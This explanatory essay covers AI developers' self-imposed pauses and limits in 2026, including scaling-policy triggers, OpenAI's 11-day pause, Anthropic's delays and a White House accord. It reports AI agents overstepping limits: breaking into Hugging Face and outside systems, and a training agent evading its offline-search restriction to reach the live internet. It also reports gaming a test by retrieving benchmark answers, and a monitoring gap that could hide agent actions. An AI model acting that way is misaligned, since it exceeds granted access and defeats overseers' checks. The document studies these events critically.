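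At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy judge whether a model has reached a threshold. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. But those directors owe shareholders the same legal duties as the other directors do, which makes it harder for them to insist on an expensive halt.

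### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first limits applied to releases. In October 2023 it described a joint board with Microsoft that approved releasing models above a certain capability but did not decide whether to train them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, extended the limits to training. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

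| Policy | When the company would stop development | What could relax the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards lag behind the model's safety level | An extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A model in training matches one whose required security is not ready | A rival crosses a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It leads, and cannot argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Losing the lead |
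| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk remains "critical" even with safeguards | A revision by the company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches "critical" capability before the company has specified adequate safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A model nears a critical capability before safeguards are ready, though other precautions might do instead | The company's choice of those precautions |
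| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Much the same | Other developers not adopting similar measures |

By April 2025 all three companies had reserved the right to do less if their rivals did less. OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce that it was adjusting its safeguards, and keep them more protective than the rival's. These clauses resemble tit-for-tat, except that each company decides for itself whether the others have defected.

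All three companies also used effective compute as a trigger for testing in their first versions. OpenAI chose a doubling, Anthropic a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind a sixfold one. The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months between tests = 12 × log(trigger) ÷ log(yearly growth)

| Trigger | If effective compute grows 12-fold a year | If it grows 40-fold a year |
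|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 6.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 8.7 months | 5.8 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests about every three months, and these would usually have come due before the other triggers were reached. None of the triggers limited how much compute a company could use.

OpenAI had to apply its clause on August 7, 2026, when it decided that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have critical abilities in cyberattack. The 2025 framework called for halting development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. Some Astra training and testing continued because it met new security requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" stayed paused until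 engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

By a generous reading, OpenAI kept its promise, because it specified safeguards and stopped much of the work that did not meet them. But OpenAI wrote those safeguards itself and judged whether they were adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already planning to change the framework, which OpenAI said was part of a broader tightening of its standards. An outsider could see that the company had become more careful, but could not tell whether it was keeping the old rule or replacing it.

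### OpenAI's pauses

The August measures followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead.

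The September pause had a narrower cause. On September 20 an agent in training had to find a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines. When that failed, it guessed that the task came from a known benchmark, found the benchmark's data in the stored copy and searched it for the answer. It also used a gap in the filtering of internet addresses to reach a public chatbot.

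OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It would resume only after checking that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for other gaps. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

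OpenAI then used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and ways to move between machines and reach the internet. OpenAI said it fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

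The scope of the pause is less clear than its length. "With tool-use" might apply only to running models, or also to training and evaluating them. On the second reading, pretraining could have continued throughout, because it does not normally involve tools. When OpenAI announced the end of the pause, it mentioned resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its models, but not pretraining. The pause did not cover less capable models on either reading.

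The timing of the announcements also shows how little outsiders could observe. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days, twice as long as the pause itself, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought its most capable models were still on hold. The day before the disclosure, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

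This was still the clearest use of a self-imposed halt in AI. OpenAI stopped within days of a specific failure, stated what it would do before resuming, and found real flaws during the halt. But 11 days is too short to slow the technology much, and OpenAI probably recovered some of the time by running delayed work later. Abandoning the affected model may have set the company back more, depending on how far the training had gone.

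### Anthropic's partial pauses and six-week delay

Anthropic also paused some work during the summer, after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed three such incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by September 1, though some high-risk tasks still awaited manual review or better monitoring.

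Until then, Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. Fortune (2026) quoted one reaction calling for the next pause to come before any loss of control.

Anthropic's later delay fits that description better. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the decision was proactive and that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic wanted the time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve how it aligns the model with its intended values.

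The limit did not cover most of Anthropic's activity. The company continued to train models by other means, serve customers and run the smaller research projects that it expects will make up part of the lost time. If those experiments improve the design of the next model, the final run may start later but achieve more with the same compute. Anthropic has not said how much of the six weeks it expects to recover. If it recovered half, it would reach the next model's capability about three weeks late.

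Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, before it decided to delay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, afterward. The promise covered only pretraining of a later model, so these releases do not contradict it. But they mean that any effect on what customers can use will not appear until well into 2027.

An earlier restriction may have set the company back more. In an October post that the software blog techtrenches.dev quotes, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Because the restriction applied only to release, it kept a powerful model from most users, but Anthropic could still use the model in its own research. The 14-day wait is meant to close that loophole.

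### The 14-day wait

Under its second new limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research intended to make future models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work, and can use older models for anything. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first step toward a legal speed limit. He wants Congress to make every leading developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

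The cost of waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one before it. Suppose that research goes r times as fast with the new model. Then:

time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ r)

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8 days |
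| 50% faster | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A 14-day wait delays research by little more than a day when a new model is a modest improvement. It delays research more when the model speeds up research a great deal, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. By contrast, many of the caps on weapons restricted less as the technology advanced.

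METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before gives a rough idea of how much the waits now slow progress. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to three times, and METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Several generations of models together produced that effect, so a single new model should add much less. Anthropic's last two model announcements were 48 days apart. If it finished a qualifying model that often, and each sped up research by 10%, the waits would delay progress by about ten days a year.

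The company could also avoid some of this burden without breaking its promise, because it decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Safety research is hard to separate from capability research, since a method that stops a model from cheating in training may also make the model better at its tasks. An engineer could use the new model to develop such a method during the 14 days and apply it to the next model afterwards. Techtrenches.dev objects that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who checks the 14 days or a public log of which projects used the new model.

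### Can anyone date the delay?

The same blog objects more broadly to the six-week delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company is the source for both dates and decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. Apart from employees, only the embedded evaluators might be able to check the schedule.

Even if both dates are accurate, the announcement does not specify the length of the delay. The phrase "at least six weeks" could describe a delay of about six weeks, if the start moved from late November to early January, or 13 weeks, if it moved from November 1 to January 31.

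Anthropic's share prospectus offers some independent support. Anthropic filed it on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay and before its shares began trading. It told investors there that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a much stronger reason to be accurate there than in an essay. For this reason, Techtrenches.dev, which is otherwise scornful of the delay, accepts that the company did postpone something.

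The prospectus also shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay to accompany its call for legislation. But it does not establish what would have happened without the decision to delay. If the chips or the training data would not have been ready until January anyway, the company could have truthfully announced a delay that changed nothing. The prospectus is weaker evidence that safety measures hold a company back. It warned investors that they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", but companies tend to include a risk when in doubt because leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit.

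The blog also argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI tend to coincide with its product launches and fundraising, though it concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it suggests that they did not expect the six-week delay to do the company much harm.

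### What the companies gave up

The main reply to these doubts is that the companies moved people and computing power, which costs money whether or not outsiders can see the schedule. Axios reported that Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams after the summer's incidents. Anthropic also gave some pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

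Moving the pretraining researchers is better evidence of restraint than moving the product engineers. A capped developer can usually offset part of a delay by having idle staff improve its training methods, but researchers who are busy securing the company's systems cannot do that. The product engineers mostly worked on features for customers, so moving them probably did little to slow the development of stronger models.

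OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. It also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If that has to come out of a fixed supply of chips, the share left for the monitored work is:

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

Losing 17% of that computing for a year is equivalent to stopping the monitored work for about two months. The effect on progress should be smaller, because computing is only one input to research and the amount of computing that monitoring uses varies widely between tasks. Even so, permanent safeguards may slow OpenAI more than its 11-day pause did, although the company never presented the safeguards as a cap.

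These figures also come from the companies themselves, though they are harder to invent than a date, since hundreds of employees would know if 150 colleagues had not changed jobs. But spending on security is only partly a sacrifice. Anthropic loses its lead if a rival steals its weights, and both companies face lawsuits and angry governments if their agents break into other people's systems. They might have done much of this work even if they didn't want to slow AI down.

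Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. The 2026 cases fit this view. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's summer pauses followed failures that would have been hard to ignore. Only the six-week delay and the 14-day wait began without an incident forcing them. As of December 5, the delay had weeks left and the wait had begun five days earlier.

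### Amodei's case against relying on companies

In his second essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should rely on big technology companies' self-regulation as "a complete solution". He was arguing for a law, but techtrenches.dev points out that his statement also describes the weakness of the 14-day wait. Amodei presents the company's steps as demonstrating principles that it hopes to formalise over time. The scaling policies originally had a similar purpose, and their supporters also hoped that governments would take over.

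Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October 2026, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Only the Commerce Department could have sought to halt a model, and it would have had to show a federal judge in Washington an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text became public, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state law. Six weeks after the first report, Amodei argued that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed.

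Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be much longer than Anthropic's 14 days. It would also bind rivals, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. But under such a law, someone would have to decide when a model advances the frontier and which research makes models more capable. Anthropic's experiment could help answer those questions if the company published what its researchers did during each wait.

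### The White House accord

The US government's main response came before the proposed law, and it left the companies to set their own limits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign.

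Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
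4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for governments to turn the measures into law later. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists no limit on training compute, capability or the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

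The accord is therefore not a cap, and in one respect it is weaker than promises most of its signatories had already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. When Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI was on the ninth day of its September pause. The accord did not require the pause or affect when OpenAI could resume.

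The agreement might still make a future cap easier to check. An outside auditor who already examines a company's controls could also examine its training schedule, if the company allowed it. The regular meetings also give rivals an existing place to discuss common limits. Mint reported that Altman has proposed using the accord's work on standards to discuss perplexity. That would bring OpenAI's proposed ceiling before five other companies that have not agreed to one.
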